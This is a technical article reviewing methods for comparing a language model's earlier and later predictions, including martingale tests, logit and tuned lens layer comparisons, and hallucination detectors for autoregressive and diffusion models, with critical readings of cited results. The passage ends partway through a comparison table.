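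Sampling at a low temperature causes a milder version of the problem. At 0.5, the model writes "romantic" 69% of the time instead of 60%, and the later predictions (still calculated at a temperature of 1) give "Paris" an average probability of 0.68 instead of 0.62. The identity holds again if M, P and the text all come from the same altered rule. For greedy text, the information gain is then zero because the continuation is fixed in advance.

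Human-written text has the same effect, since its words don't follow the model's probabilities. If "ancient" followed the prefix in 70% of cases in a collection of travel writing, a perfect readout would have an average gap of 0.32 there instead of 0.27. The extra 0.05 comes from the difference between the model and the writers, not from a fault in the readout.

### Do a model's beliefs drift?

A martingale is a sequence whose expected next value always equals its present value. The model's probability for "Paris" at a fixed position is one automatically when it comes from rollouts. It starts at 0.62 and moves to 0.9 or 0.2, with an average of 0.62. Martingale tests on language models look for something further, which is that predictions for different positions agree on average:

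$$p(Z_{n+1} = z \mid z_1, \ldots, z_n) = p(Z_{n+k} = z \mid z_1, \ldots, z_n)$$

We have no reason to expect ordinary prose to satisfy this condition, since the word after "in" and the word after that have quite different distributions. The condition makes sense for data whose order carries no information, such as patients' results in a clinical trial.

The idea comes from statistics. In *Martingale posterior distributions*, Fong, Holmes and Walker (2021) treat uncertainty as the result of missing observations. Their method, predictive resampling, draws a value for the next observation, adds it to the data, and repeats until the dataset is effectively complete. Running the process many times gives a range of completed datasets, and so a range of values for any quantity of interest. The martingale condition makes the estimate in each run converge and keeps the average across runs equal to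 the present estimate.

Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024) applied this to language models in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?* A Bayesian reasoner uses the rules of probability to update its probabilities on new evidence, and its predictions must satisfy the martingale condition when the order of the data doesn't matter. In their example, a drug company has results for 50 of 100 patients and uses a language model to fill in the rest. The prediction for patient 51 should not change, on average, if the model first generates results for patients 52 to 100, because generated results are not new evidence.

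In the simplest experiment, the prompt contained 50 random zeros and ones, with the probability of a one set at 0.3, 0.5 or 0.7. The models then continued the sequence for 25 or 100 more values. One check compared the average of the early values in the continuation with the average of the late ones. Another tested whether a drawn value predicted how the later values would change. For both checks, the researchers calculated the range in which a Bayesian model's results would fall 95% of the time.

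Over 25 values, most models stayed within the range, with GPT-4 the main exception. Over 100 values, deviations were more frequent. With numbers drawn from a bell curve, every model except GPT-3.5 clearly failed. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 failed on a synthetic set of symptoms and diagnoses written as text. Falck and colleagues conclude that the models do not learn from examples in a prompt in a Bayesian way.

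That is a fair reading for these models, which also included Llama 2 and Mistral 7B, but long continuations are a harsh test. Falck and colleagues note that small lapses accumulate, so they concentrated on short continuations and removed outliers. For example, a model with a 1% chance of losing track of the task at each value has a 22% chance of doing so within 25 values and a 63% chance within 100. All the models are now old, and the datasets were deliberately artificial.

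Falck and colleagues call a violation an "introspective hallucination" because the model's average prediction changes when the only new input is its own output. Hallucination usually means stating something false about the world, which the invented values needn't do.

Kim and colleagues applied the test to ordinary multiple-choice questions. They instructed Llama-3.1-8B to answer the same question many times in one continuous output and tracked its probabilities for each option. Averaged over many runs, the probabilities drifted for about the first five answers, which violates the martingale condition, and then levelled off.

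The levelling off doesn't prove that the later part satisfies the condition. A model that picks A or B at random and then alternates would, averaged over many runs, give each answer half the time at every step, even though each answer after the first is predictable from the one before. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that stable averages are necessary but not sufficient.

They found two ways to reduce the drift. One puts a few answers from separate, ordinary runs into the prompt as "seeds". The other fine-tunes the model so that its early predictions match its later ones, which they estimate by averaging over rollouts. On 50 questions from three benchmarks, both reduced the drift in Llama-3.1-8B and OLMo-3-7B, and combining them worked best.

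The accuracy figures are a reason to doubt that the settled distribution is the model's true belief. On CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday reasoning questions, Llama-3.1-8B's settled answers were right only 50% of the time without seeds. The model was right 78% of the time when asked once, and also when it answered repeatedly with five seeds. The instruction to keep answering seems to have made the model settle on a worse distribution.

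Less drift also didn't reliably improve calibration (how well confidence matches accuracy). Using five seeds raised the calibration error on CommonsenseQA from 0.127 to 0.197, but adding fine-tuning lowered it to 0.067, below the 0.107 for a single direct answer.

### How a noisy measurement imitates overreaction

Some martingale tests need only a belief measured before and after new information, without rollouts. The *Martingale Score* of He, Shirado and colleagues (2025) is the slope of a regression that predicts the change in a belief from its starting value. A positive slope means that beliefs tend to move further in the direction they already lean, which the researchers call entrenchment. They measured beliefs by having GPT-4o rate each step of a model's written reasoning, and found positive slopes in 51 of 54 setups. The average slope per step was small for forecasting questions, at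 0.037.

Errors in the measured belief distort this slope. If the first reading is too high by chance, the next one will probably be lower, so the belief seems to fall back without any real change. For a perfectly rational reasoner, random errors produce a negative slope equal in size to the fraction of the variance in the starting readings that comes from noise. If that fraction is a tenth, the slope is −0.1, which is larger in size than most of the effects He and colleagues report. But random noise can't explain their positive slopes, because it biases the slope downward.

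Akke, Yang and colleagues (2026) corrected for this bias in *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains*. Five recent models proposed batches of experiments and received the results. Even after the correction, the slopes were negative at every step, so the models overreacted to new data. He and colleagues found the opposite sign, possibly because their models reasoned without new outside evidence.

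Akke and colleagues also used a test from *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*, by the economists Augenblick and Rabin (2019). Like the information gain, it starts from the principle that a rational person's beliefs should move, on average, only as much as their uncertainty falls. The test measures movement by the squared change in a probability π, and uncertainty by π(1−π). In the weekend example, the average squared change for "Paris" is 0.118, and uncertainty falls from 0.236 to an average of 0.118, so movement equals the fall in uncertainty. Among more than 3,000 people forecasting world events, movement exceeded the fall in uncertainty by 20%.

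The test can't detect violations of the martingale condition when the starting probability is 0.5. Someone who always moves from 0.5 to 0.75 clearly violates the condition, but the test misses it because the squared change and the fall in uncertainty are both 0.0625.

Augenblick and Rabin note that KL divergence and entropy can replace their two measures. This gives a cheap check on a readout, using one sampled run per position and no rollouts:

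$$\text{excess} = \text{average of } \big[\, \text{KL}(P \| Q) - (H(Q) - H(P)) \,\big]$$

Here H is entropy. The excess is zero on average if Q equals M. With the faulty readout that gives "Paris" 0.80, the excess is 0.25 nats because Q was too confident. An underconfident readout makes it negative. The excess can also be zero for a wrong Q, such as one that always gives an even split, so passing this check is weaker evidence that Q is right than agreement with rollouts.

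### Subtracting the expected gap

With rollouts, a researcher can calculate the normal gap at each position and remove it.

1. Choose the target position, the sampling settings and any grouping of tokens, then read Q from the prefix.
2. Sample rollouts from the unaltered model, save the later prediction from each, and average these to get M.
3. Average the KL divergence of the saved predictions from M. This is the information gain, and so the gap to expect from new text alone.
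4. Calculate KL(M‖Q), the readout error.
5. In a fresh run from the same prefix, measure KL(P‖Q) and subtract the information gain. Repeat for many positions and average the remainders.

A sequential prediction head already receives the tokens in between, so there is no information gain to subtract. For a readout limited to the prefix, the average remainder after subtracting the information gain should match the average readout error. If it is clearly larger or smaller, the text probably didn't follow the model's own probabilities. The average is a poor standard for judging a single run, since even a perfect readout has gaps of 0.20 and 0.37 in the example. Comparing that run's KL(P‖M) with the spread of values from the rollouts works better.

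The number of rollouts matters because M is itself an estimate. Calculating M from the same later predictions it is compared with makes the information gain look too small and the readout error too large, by equal amounts on average. In the weekend example, this bias is about 0.025 nats with 10 rollouts and 0.0025 with 100, so with 10 rollouts a perfect readout would seem to have an error of about 0.025 nats. Calculating M from half of the rollouts and comparing it with the later predictions from the other half makes the information gain look too large, so using both methods gives a rough range for the information gain.

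The subtraction doesn't work if runs are selected by their outcome. Suppose the couple in the example went to Paris, so "Rome" is false. With a perfect readout, runs that end in "Rome" have an average gap of 0.34 nats, and runs that end in "Paris" have 0.22. The false answers have wider gaps only because they mostly follow the less likely word. If the couple had gone to Rome, the gaps would be the same, but wider gaps would seem to indicate a true answer.

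## Comparing shallow and deep predictions of the same token

When a shallow and a deep prediction use the same prefix, they differ only because of extra computation and readout error. A model may therefore be more trustworthy when it settles on an answer in its middle layers and keeps it than when its answer changes in the last few layers, but studies since 2024 support this for some models and tasks and contradict it for others.

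### The logit lens and the tuned lens

For a middle layer ℓ, the logit lens gives the prediction

$$Q^{\ell} = \text{softmax}\big(W \, \text{LN}(h^{\ell})\big)$$

The lens needs no training, but the model's own training fitted its final step to last-layer states. A middle layer can store the same information in a different form, and the logit lens then returns the wrong words. The tuned lens first corrects the state, using a table of weights A and an offset b that it learns separately for each layer:

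$$Q^{\ell} = \text{softmax}\big(W \, \text{LN}(A_{\ell} h^{\ell} + b_{\ell})\big)$$

Training makes KL(P‖Q) as small as possible on ordinary text, where P is the model's final prediction. The model itself does not change.

Even the best possible lens would not fully match the final prediction. Later layers still add information from earlier tokens, so many different prefixes can produce nearly the same state at layer ℓ. The best Q for that state is the average of the final predictions for those prefixes, much as the rollout marginal is an average over continuations. If a state contained no information about its prefix, a well-trained lens would return overall word frequencies.

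The first layers come close to this. In *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?*, Gupta, Yeung and colleagues (2026) read predictions from every layer of four open models on Wikipedia passages cut off at random points. After the first layer of Pythia-6.9B, the tuned lens's top prediction was one of the ten most frequent tokens more than 75% of the time, compared with about a third of the time for the final prediction. The logit lens mostly returned rare tokens in early layers, which they attributed to its inability to decode those layers. A gap between an early logit-lens prediction and P is therefore largely readout error.

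Gupta and colleagues describe the common words as guesses the model makes before it has enough context. To check that the tuned lens had not simply learned to prefer common words, they retrained it with the influence of "the" cut by a factor of 1,000. "The" was still the second most frequent top prediction in early layers. This makes it less likely that the lens alone produced the early predictions of common words, although they tested only one word.

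### Agreement between layers as a confidence score

In *Calibrating Reasoning in Language Models with Internal Consistency*, Xie, Guo and colleagues (2024) tested whether agreement between layers can distinguish correct reasoning from incorrect reasoning. The models answered true-or-false questions after writing out their reasoning. At the answer position, the researchers applied the logit lens to every layer and called the results latent predictions.

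Raw latent predictions were strongly biased. On PrOntoQA, a set of logic puzzles about invented creatures, the second-to-last layer of Llama-2-7B gave "True" a probability above 90% whatever the question. If every middle layer had this bias, an agreement score would be near 1 for every "True" answer and near 0 for every "False" one. The score would then show which answer the model gave, but not whether that answer was right.

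The method therefore balances the two answers before it measures agreement:

1. Sample several reasoning paths for each question, 40 in the main experiments.
2. At each layer, divide the probability of "True" by the combined probability of "True" and "False".
3. Find the median of this share over the whole dataset, separately for each layer. A layer's latent prediction is "True" if its share reaches the median, and "False" otherwise. With a median of 0.94, a share of 0.92 counts as "False".
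4. Calculate the fraction of earlier layers that agree with the last layer, L:

$$\text{consistency} = \frac{1}{L-1} \sum_{\ell=1}^{L-1} \mathbf{1}\{\hat{y}^{\ell} = \hat{y}^{L}\}$$

5. Add up the scores of all the paths that reach each answer, and choose the answer with the larger total.

The last step is self-consistency with weighted votes. In one PrOntoQA puzzle, Mistral-7B had to decide whether Polly, a "jompus", is "amenable". The highest-scoring path, at 0.875, followed the stated rules to the right answer. The lowest-scoring path, at 0.656, used a rule that was not in the puzzle and reached the wrong answer. These weights are fairly close, so they can change the result only when the vote is narrow. Even if every right path scored 0.875 and every wrong one 0.656, the weights would overturn a wrong majority of 22 to 18 but not one of 23 to 17.

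The tests covered two logic datasets, PrOntoQA and ProofWriter, as well as questions about a coin after several flips and yes-or-no questions about a passage. The table gives average accuracy over the four datasets, in percent. "Last-layer confidence" weights each path by the difference between the probabilities of the top two answer tokens, so it doesn't need the middle layers.

| Model | Greedy decoding | Plain vote | Weighted by last-layer confidence | Weighted by layer agreement |
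|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 60.6 | 61.8 | 62.2 | 62.4 |
| Llama-2-13B | 67.9 | 68.9 | 69.9 | 70.6 |
| Mistral-7B | 71.2 | 74.6 | 74.9 | 76.1 |
| Mixtral-8×7B | 76.8 | 79.6 | 80.1 | 80.6 |

Xie and colleagues report improvements of 1.8 to 4.9 points, which match the differences from greedy decoding. Most of the improvement comes from voting. Layer agreement improves on a plain vote by 0.6 to 1.7 points, and on a vote weighted by last-layer confidence by only 0.2 to 1.2 points. With least-to-most prompting, in which the model first splits the question into easier ones, last-layer confidence did better than layer agreement for three of the four models.

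A version with learned weights for each layer beat the plain vote by 1.3 to 3.6 points across both kinds of prompt. Weights learned on PrOntoQA worked almost as well on the other datasets, so some layers seem more informative than others regardless of the task. But unlike the original score, this version needs training on 500 held-out examples.

The balancing step also limits where the method applies. The median is a sensible threshold for these datasets because they contain equal numbers of true and false statements. If 80% of the statements were true, using the median would change many correct latent predictions from "True" to "False". The step also can't be applied to a single question, because there are no other predictions from which to calculate a median.

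The paper also found that having the model write out its reasoning improved its answers but lowered the agreement between its layers. Among the reasoned answers, wrong ones still had lower agreement than right ones. The agreement score can therefore help rank answers that a model produced in the same way, but if agreement falls after the prompt changes, that doesn't necessarily mean the answers got worse.

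Xie and colleagues suspect that later layers fail to use some of the information that the middle layers compute. Towards the end of the reasoning in Llama-2-7B, linear probes trained to recognize the true answer were more accurate on middle layers than on later ones. But a probe can extract information in ways that the model doesn't, so this finding alone can't establish that the later layers made the answer worse.

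### A shallow head against the full model

A shallow prediction can also come from a sequential prediction module. Herrmann, Alcaide and colleagues (2025), in *Multiple Token Divergence*, measure its gap from the full model's prediction at every token:

$$\text{MTD} = \text{KL}\big(P_{\text{full}} \,\|\, P_{\text{shallow}}\big)$$

In the earlier example, the full model gives "City" 0.75 and the module gives it 0.55, so the divergence is 0.09 nats if all other tokens are grouped together. Herrmann and colleagues interpret a high divergence as a sign of computational effort, because a shortcut that takes little compute could not reproduce the full model's prediction. ICLR, a machine-learning conference, lists *Multiple Token Divergence* among its 2026 papers.

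They first trained small models on five artificial tasks. In the only demanding one, the model had to work out the rules of an unfamiliar formal language from the text so far. The other four were reciting memorized sequences, continuing sequences from ten languages seen in training, modelling random tokens, and copying. The divergence was high for the unfamiliar languages and low for the other tasks. When they withheld the newest token from the module, the divergence was also high for the ten known languages, because it then included the effect of new text.

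The same pattern was weaker in MiMo-7B, an open model from Xiaomi with a built-in module. On MATH, a set of problems graded from 1 to 5 by difficulty, the average divergence over a worked solution rose with difficulty, but the correlation was 0.18, which accounts for only about 3% of the variation in difficulty. The model's ordinary loss, the average negative logarithm of the probability it gave to each token, fell slightly as the problems got harder.

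To test how the measures relate to correctness, Herrmann and colleagues had MiMo-7B attempt each problem ten times. They paired a right solution with a wrong one to the same problem, so the problem's difficulty can't explain differences within a pair. The right solution had the lower divergence in 67.1% of pairs and the lower loss in 73.3%. When one solution had both the lower divergence and the lower loss, it was right 80.4% of the time.

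Together, the three percentages imply that the two measures agree on about 66% of pairs and that the loss is right on about 59% of the rest. Following both measures when they agree and the loss when they disagree gives the same choices as using the loss alone, so the divergence helps mainly by identifying the pairs where the loss is more reliable. In Mistral-7B, for which the researchers trained their own modules, the divergence picked the right MATH solution only 57% to 58% of the time.

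The direction of the relationship with correctness isn't stable either. In earlier work on a Llama model with 3 billion parameters, Herrmann and other colleagues used a related measure, based on how predictable the hidden states are, and found that right answers had higher values. They suggest that some models tend to overcomplicate their reasoning and others to oversimplify it. The divergence also depends on the size of the module, because a stronger shortcut leaves a smaller gap. Mistral-7B's average divergence fell from 0.55 with a one-layer module to 0.43 with three layers, so there is no general threshold above which a value is suspicious.

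Herrmann and colleagues also used the gap to steer the model, by sampling from a distribution shifted towards or away from the module's prediction. In preliminary tests, this did not clearly improve the reasoning of large models. Lower divergence may therefore be correlated with correct solutions without helping to produce them.

### Detecting hallucination from changes between layers

Badu (2026), in *Prediction of Prediction (PoP)*, applies layer comparisons directly to hallucination. Despite its name, the method does not decode a prediction from any middle layer. It rescales the hidden states and measures how far each one turns from the state before it:

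$$\delta^{\ell} = 1 - \cos\big(\hat{h}^{\ell}, \hat{h}^{\ell-1}\big)$$

A distance of 0 means the same direction, and 2 means opposite directions. A small network takes these distances as input, along with a summary of the states and the change in that summary since the previous token. It is trained on labelled answers to output a risk for each token, and the average risk determines the score for the whole answer.

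Badu tested the method on TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that invite common misconceptions. The results below are for Llama-3-8B-Instruct. AUROC is the chance that a detector scores a random wrong answer above a random right one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

| Detector | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Entropy of the next-token distribution | 0.542 |
| Perplexity of the answer | 0.561 |
| Probe on layer 16 | 0.638 |
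| Probe on layer 32 | 0.661 |
| Semantic entropy (disagreement in meaning among five samples) | 0.741 |
| Separate model that checks whether statements follow from a text | 0.748 |
| Prediction of Prediction | 0.755 |

The method's main practical advantage is speed. It adds 0.3 milliseconds to the 24.1 milliseconds the model takes per token, while semantic entropy raises the total to 120.5 milliseconds.

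The accuracy advantage is much less certain. Badu held out 15% of the questions for testing, or about 123. With one answer per question and about half of the answers wrong, the standard error of an AUROC near 0.755 is roughly 0.04. The lead of 0.014 over semantic entropy could easily come from which questions ended up in the test set, and Badu gives no confidence intervals.

It is also hard to tell how much the layer changes contribute. Used alone, they reached an AUROC of 0.701, compared with 0.672 for features of the states without the changes and 0.668 for the best single layer. These differences are small for a test set of this size. Because the network learns how to use the distances, the AUROC doesn't show whether wrong answers involve more or less change between layers.

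The paper reports a loss of under 3.5 points in other models and datasets, but its table lists a drop of 4.3 points for Mistral-7B on HaluEval, a benchmark that includes deliberately generated falsehoods. All tests were in English, on models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Badu describes the link to factual errors as a correlation because none of the experiments altered the hidden states to see whether the answers changed.

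### When late change is useful work

Late changes are common in ordinary text. In Gupta and colleagues' Wikipedia passages, later layers replaced roughly 60% to 80% of the top predictions from the earliest layers. A change this common is weak evidence of an error. Suppose 10% of a model's answers are wrong, and the early prediction changes in 90% of the wrong answers and 80% of the right ones. Seeing a change then raises the chance of an error only from 10% to about 11%.

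The layer at which a prediction settles also depends on the kind of word. In Pythia-6.9B and Llama3-8B, words such as "the" first became the top prediction at around layer 5 on average, but nouns, verbs and adjectives took until about layer 20. When Pythia-6.9B correctly recalled a three-token answer, the first token emerged at around layer 27 of 32, the second at about layer 20 and the third at about layer 12. A detector that treats a late prediction as a warning sign would therefore flag the start of many correct answers.

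Gupta and colleagues also examined wrong answers, using Gemini 2.5 to mark where each one ended. Correct answers with several tokens had needed more layers than those with one, but this difference disappeared among wrong answers. The researchers suggest that recalling a wrong fact may take less effort, whereas an alarm based on late change would only work if the opposite were true.

Their multiple-choice experiments help explain why it can be normal for a prediction to change in late layers. In the first half of the network, the valid options, such as A, B, C and D, rose to the top of the tuned lens's predictions. In the second half, the leading option kept switching, with some preference for A in the middle layers of Pythia-6.9B. When that model classified film reviews as positive or negative, "positive" led on average until the last layer. A correct final answer of "negative" would therefore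 often differ from the predictions at most earlier layers, even though the tuned lens is trained to correct those predictions.

The researchers also checked the two steps without a lens. They took the hidden state at the answer position of a review question and inserted it at the same layer while the model was answering a multiple-choice question. When they did this at an early layer, the model still answered with one of the four letters, but at a later layer it answered "positive" or "negative". In three of the four models, this change happened near the layer that the tuned lens indicated. It did not in Llama3-8B, partly because the lens ranked "neutral" among the top choices even though it wasn't an option.

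This is good evidence that the model first assembles the permitted answers and only later selects one. The transplants don't show that every late switch improves the answer. But if the later layers make the choice, disagreement with the middle layers would be normal, whether the choice is right or wrong.

*Think Deep, Not Just Long* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026) found that answers tended to be better when predictions settled in later layers. For each token, the researchers calculated the Jensen-Shannon divergence between every layer's logit-lens prediction and the final prediction. A token counted as "deep-thinking" if this divergence did not fall to 0.5 (apparently in bits, where the maximum is 1) until roughly the last 15% of the layers. In GPT-OSS-120B, an open reasoning model with 36 layers, that means the last six. Words such as "and" often settled early, while results after an equals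 sign settled late.

The researchers tested eight versions of reasoning models on three sets of competition maths problems and one set of graduate-level science questions. In 30 of the 32 combinations of model version and question set, responses with a larger share of deep-thinking tokens were more often right, and the average correlation was 0.687. Each correlation used only five points, because the researchers sorted the responses into five groups and averaged the accuracy within each. Averaging removes most of the variation between individual responses, so the average correlation overstates how well the share could identify a single wrong response.

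In a more demanding test, Chen and colleagues sampled 48 responses to each question, kept the half with the largest share of deep-thinking tokens, and took a vote among those. For GPT-OSS-120B at its medium reasoning setting, accuracy was between 0 and 2 points higher than with a vote over all 48, using about half the compute. They calculated each response's share from only its first 50 tokens, although responses to one of the maths sets averaged about 6,400. At that point the model has barely started on the problem, so the share may reflect how it begins a solution more than any late change in its answer.

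Chen and colleagues' result doesn't directly contradict what Xie and colleagues found with their agreement score. The agreement score covers a single true-or-false answer from older models and corrects for each layer's bias, while the deep-thinking share covers whole stretches of reasoning and uses an uncorrected lens. Calculating both measures on the same responses would help show whether the opposite signs come from the models or from the choice of tokens.

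## Comparing successive drafts in diffusion language models

A diffusion language model outputs both predictions, Q and P, as it revises its draft, so it needs no separate readout. Wang, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *Time Is a Feature*, compared successive drafts and found that the model sometimes predicts a right answer partway through and then replaces it with a wrong one. Most hallucination detectors for these models instead track how uncertain the model is at each step.

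### One answer in four steps

After each round, the decoding procedure keeps a few predictions, usually the most confident, and masks the rest again for the next step. In *TRE*, Weng, Qian and colleagues (2026) call a position unrevealed when it is open, revealing when it is being filled, and revealed when it is fixed.

In a hypothetical example, someone asks which Irish county Connemara is in, and the model writes a four-word answer, one word per step. The table shows the top prediction for each position.

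| Step | Position 1 | Position 2 | Position 3 | Position 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | It's (being filled) | in (open) | Galway (open) | Galway (open) |
| 2 | It's (fixed) | in (being filled) | Galway (open) | Galway (open) |
| 3 | It's (fixed) | in (fixed) | County (being filled) | Galway (open) |
| 4 | It's (fixed) | in (fixed) | County (fixed) | Galway (being filled) |

The first two drafts read "It's in Galway Galway" because the model predicts each blank separately. Its predictions don't yet fix whether "County" comes before the name, so "Galway" is the most likely token at both positions. The top token at position 3 then changes to "County", although the answer stays the same throughout. Comparing the answers in two drafts is therefore safer than comparing the tokens at one position.

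At step 3, the model's probabilities for position 4 are 0.45 for "Galway", 0.45 for a full stop or comma combined, 0.04 for "Mayo" and 0.06 for everything else. Once the model has filled in "County", punctuation becomes unlikely, and the probabilities at step 4 are 0.90 for "Galway", 0.08 for "Mayo" and 0.02 for everything else. The KL divergence between the two steps is 0.66 nats, all of it due to the new word, as in the Madison Square Garden example.

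The lack of a separate readout removes one source of error, but Q can still be an unreliable forecast of the final draft. Training teaches the model to predict hidden words from visible ones, but the final word also depends on the decoding procedure. With the probabilities above, always taking the top token produces "County" and then "Galway" every time, even though Q gives "Galway" a probability of only 0.45. A researcher still needs rollouts from the same draft to find out how large a gap is normal.

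*OSCAR* (Shah, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) explains that in the usual procedure, a fixed token never changes and every later step builds on it. An answer that the model "overwrites" was therefore only a provisional prediction for positions that were still open. Many provisional predictions survive. *CreditDecoding* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues) found that models often predict the right token several steps before they are confident enough to fix it.

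### Right answers that disappear

*Time Is a Feature* uses the term "temporal oscillation" for the loss of a correct answer in a later draft. In one example, the open diffusion model LLaDA-8B-Instruct gives the correct answer to a maths problem, 25, at step 55 of 64, but its final answer is 2.

To measure how often this happens, Wang and colleagues extracted the answer from every draft. They compared the percentage of questions with a right final answer to the percentage with a right answer in at least one draft. For LLaDA-8B on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, these figures were 68.5% and 80.5% with 128-token responses. The model therefore got 12.0% of the questions right at some step but wrong at the end.

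The table gives this share for two models at three response lengths. MATH500 contains competition problems, SVAMP short arithmetic word problems, and Countdown problems that require combining three given numbers to reach a target.

| Benchmark | LLaDA-8B, 128 tokens | 256 | 512 | LLaDA-1.5, 128 tokens | 256 | 512 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 12.0 | 8.9 | 2.1 | 11.7 | 9.5 | 2.5 |
| MATH500 | 12.8 | 12.2 | 11.4 | 10.8 | 15.0 | 13.8 |
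| SVAMP | 7.3 | 6.0 | 2.0 | 5.4 | 4.0 | 2.7 |
| Countdown | 7.8 | 6.2 | 4.7 | 9.0 | 5.9 | 4.7 |

In the GSM8K example, lost answers make up 38% of all wrong answers (12.0 out of 31.5). But a question counts as lost even if the right answer appeared in only one draft. Some of these right answers must be luck, because there are dozens of drafts and the answers are often small whole numbers. Longer responses lose far fewer right answers on GSM8K and SVAMP, but not on MATH500.

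Revision also corrects many more answers than it spoils. On SVAMP, about 39% of LLaDA-8B's first drafts had the right answer, compared with 84% of its final drafts. So for every 100 questions, at least 45 answers changed from not right to right, while about 7 changed from right to wrong. A check that flagged every final answer that differed from the first draft would flag at least 45 right answers per 100 questions and at most 16 wrong ones.

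A better measure looks at how the answers are spread over the whole run. Temporal semantic entropy groups the drafts by the meaning of their answers and calculates the entropy of the group sizes. If p_k is the share of drafts in group k, then

$$\text{TSE} = -\sum_k p_k \ln p_k$$

If 24 of 32 drafts give the answer 25 and the other 8 give 2, the entropy is 0.56 nats. If all 32 agree, it is zero. On all four benchmarks, entropy was lower on average for questions where the final answer was right than for those where it was wrong. This is direct evidence that consistency between drafts is related to correctness, at least in maths.

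The measure ignores order, however, so eight drafts with a different answer count the same whether they come at the end or are scattered through the run. It is also zero when a model gives the same wrong answer from start to finish. And we can't tell from a difference in averages how well the measure would identify individual wrong answers.

### Voting across drafts and rewarding stability

If the right answer is somewhere among the drafts, a vote might recover it. Temporal voting works like self-consistency, except that the votes come from the drafts of a single run, so it needs almost no extra compute. Wang and colleagues got the best results when they gave later drafts much more weight:

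$$f(t) = e^{5(1 - t/T)}$$

Here T is the number of steps, and t counts down towards zero as the draft nears completion. The last draft has well over 100 times the weight of the first.

Averaged over the four benchmarks and three lengths, the weighted vote raised accuracy by 1.5 points for LLaDA-8B and 1.2 for LLaDA-1.5. Always choosing the best of LLaDA-8B's drafts would have gained 7.8 points, so the vote achieved about a fifth of the possible gain. The researchers chose the 5 in the formula because it did best on these same benchmarks, which may slightly inflate the gains. With equal weights, LLaDA-8B's accuracy fell by 0.8 points on average, because the early drafts are often poor. Agreement between drafts is therefore useful only if most of the drafts come from late enough in the run.

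They also used reinforcement learning to make the models more stable without needing correct answers. Responses with lower temporal semantic entropy earn higher rewards, and the entropy is calculated only from drafts in the second half of the run. The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy LLaDA-8B gained from this training, averaged over the three lengths.

| Reward | GSM8K | MATH500 | SVAMP | Countdown |
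|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers (needs an answer key) | 1.1 | 4.1 | 4.9 | 15.1 |
| Stable drafts (needs no answer key) | 0.7 | 2.7 | 4.8 | 24.7 |
| Both | 2.0 | 4.3 | 6.6 | 25.3 |

The gain from stability alone on Countdown is striking, but all of these figures are probably too high. The researchers tested the model every 100 training steps between steps 600 and 8,000 and reported the best result, so the figure for each trained version is the highest of up to 75 scores. Comparisons between the rows are more reliable than the figures themselves. The trained model's responses also became shorter, and the researchers suspect that shorter responses may themselves reduce oscillation.

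Favoring stable answers can also reinforce mistakes. On Sudoku puzzles, fewer than 5% of the drafts were right on average. At the longest response length, voting lowered accuracy from 5.5% to 2.8%, and training for stability alone lowered it to 3.3%.

### Detectors that follow the whole revision

Diffusion language models particularly need hallucination detectors. Guo and Tan found in *Lost in Diffusion* that current diffusion models hallucinate more than left-to-right models matched for architecture, size and pretrained weights. Five detectors use how a draft changes as the model revises it. Researchers have tested them mainly on short questions from TriviaQA (general knowledge), HotpotQA (questions that require combining several facts) and CommonsenseQA (multiple-choice).

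*TraceDet* (Chang, Yu and colleagues, 2025), the earliest of the five, describes three patterns in wrong answers. Some mixed true and false content during revision, some switched between several wrong guesses, and some kept the same wrong answer throughout. The detector's input is the entropy of each token's distribution at each step, not the predicted tokens, because a numerical representation of the tokens was very large and often caused numerical errors. A small network learns which steps to keep, and a classifier uses the entropies from those steps to decide whether the answer is wrong. Both learn from answers labeled for correctness. Averaging the entropy over all steps did considerably worse.

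Much of a short answer's row is padding, which provides little evidence of whether the answer is true. *DynHD* (Qian, Tan and colleagues, 2026) therefore removes the padding and records the average entropy, the highest entropy and the average of the few highest entropies at each step. One network learns from correct answers how these values normally develop for a given question. A second network, trained on right and wrong answers, compares the actual values with the expected ones. Entropy tends to fall smoothly in correct answers, but in wrong ones it often stalls or rises again near the end.

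Leaving the padding in lowered the method's AUROC for LLaDA-8B on TriviaQA from about 0.86 to 0.74, which is TraceDet's level. On HotpotQA, the method kept a clear lead even with the padding.

TRE needs no labels or training. It adds up the entropy of each token at the step when the model fills it in, with more weight for later steps:

$$\text{TRE} = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \frac{t}{T} \sum_{i \text{ filled at } t} H_t(i)$$

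In the Connemara example, "Galway" has an entropy of about 0.38 nats at step 4 and a weight of 1. If "County" had a probability of 0.50 at step 3, "Galway" 0.45 and everything else 0.05, the entropy would be 0.86, or 0.64 after weighting. Doubt about the wording would therefore add more to the score here than doubt about the county.

Each token enters the sum only once, so TRE doesn't compare a position's earlier and later predictions. Weighting the tokens by time also adds little. It raised Weng and colleagues' AUROC for LLaDA-8B from 0.811 to 0.822 on TriviaQA and left it at 0.790 on CommonsenseQA. They point out that late tokens differ most between right and wrong answers. This may be partly because the decoding procedure fills the most certain positions first and the doubtful ones last.

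*TDGNet* (Hemmat, Torr and colleagues, 2026) uses attention instead of entropy. It treats tokens as points in a network and connects two when one attends strongly to the other. A model, again trained on correctness labels, follows how these connections and the tokens' hidden states change over the steps. For LLaDA-8B, following all the steps gave an average AUROC of 0.68, slightly above the 0.66 from a similar detector that used only the halfway step.

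*DeMTS* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), the newest of the five, keeps the entropy of every token at every step, along with the model's internal representation of the token. Zhang, Wang and colleagues argue that earlier detectors lose information by condensing either the tokens or the steps. Their method sorts the token signals into a few groups, then tracks how the groups change and affect each other. It needs labels too. They report that it outperforms existing detectors on two models and three benchmarks.

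The table compares the reported averages for the other four. "Output-only" methods use finished answers and their probabilities, for example by measuring the similarity between several answers to the same question. TDGNet's averages include a fourth dataset, which contains maths problems.

| Detector | Signal over the steps | Needs labels | LLaDA-8B | Best output-only method | Dream-7B | Best output-only method |
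|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TraceDet | entropy at selected steps | yes | 0.72 | 0.60 | 0.81 | 0.67 |
| DynHD | entropy compared with an expected curve | yes | 0.84 | 0.60 | 0.84 | 0.67 |
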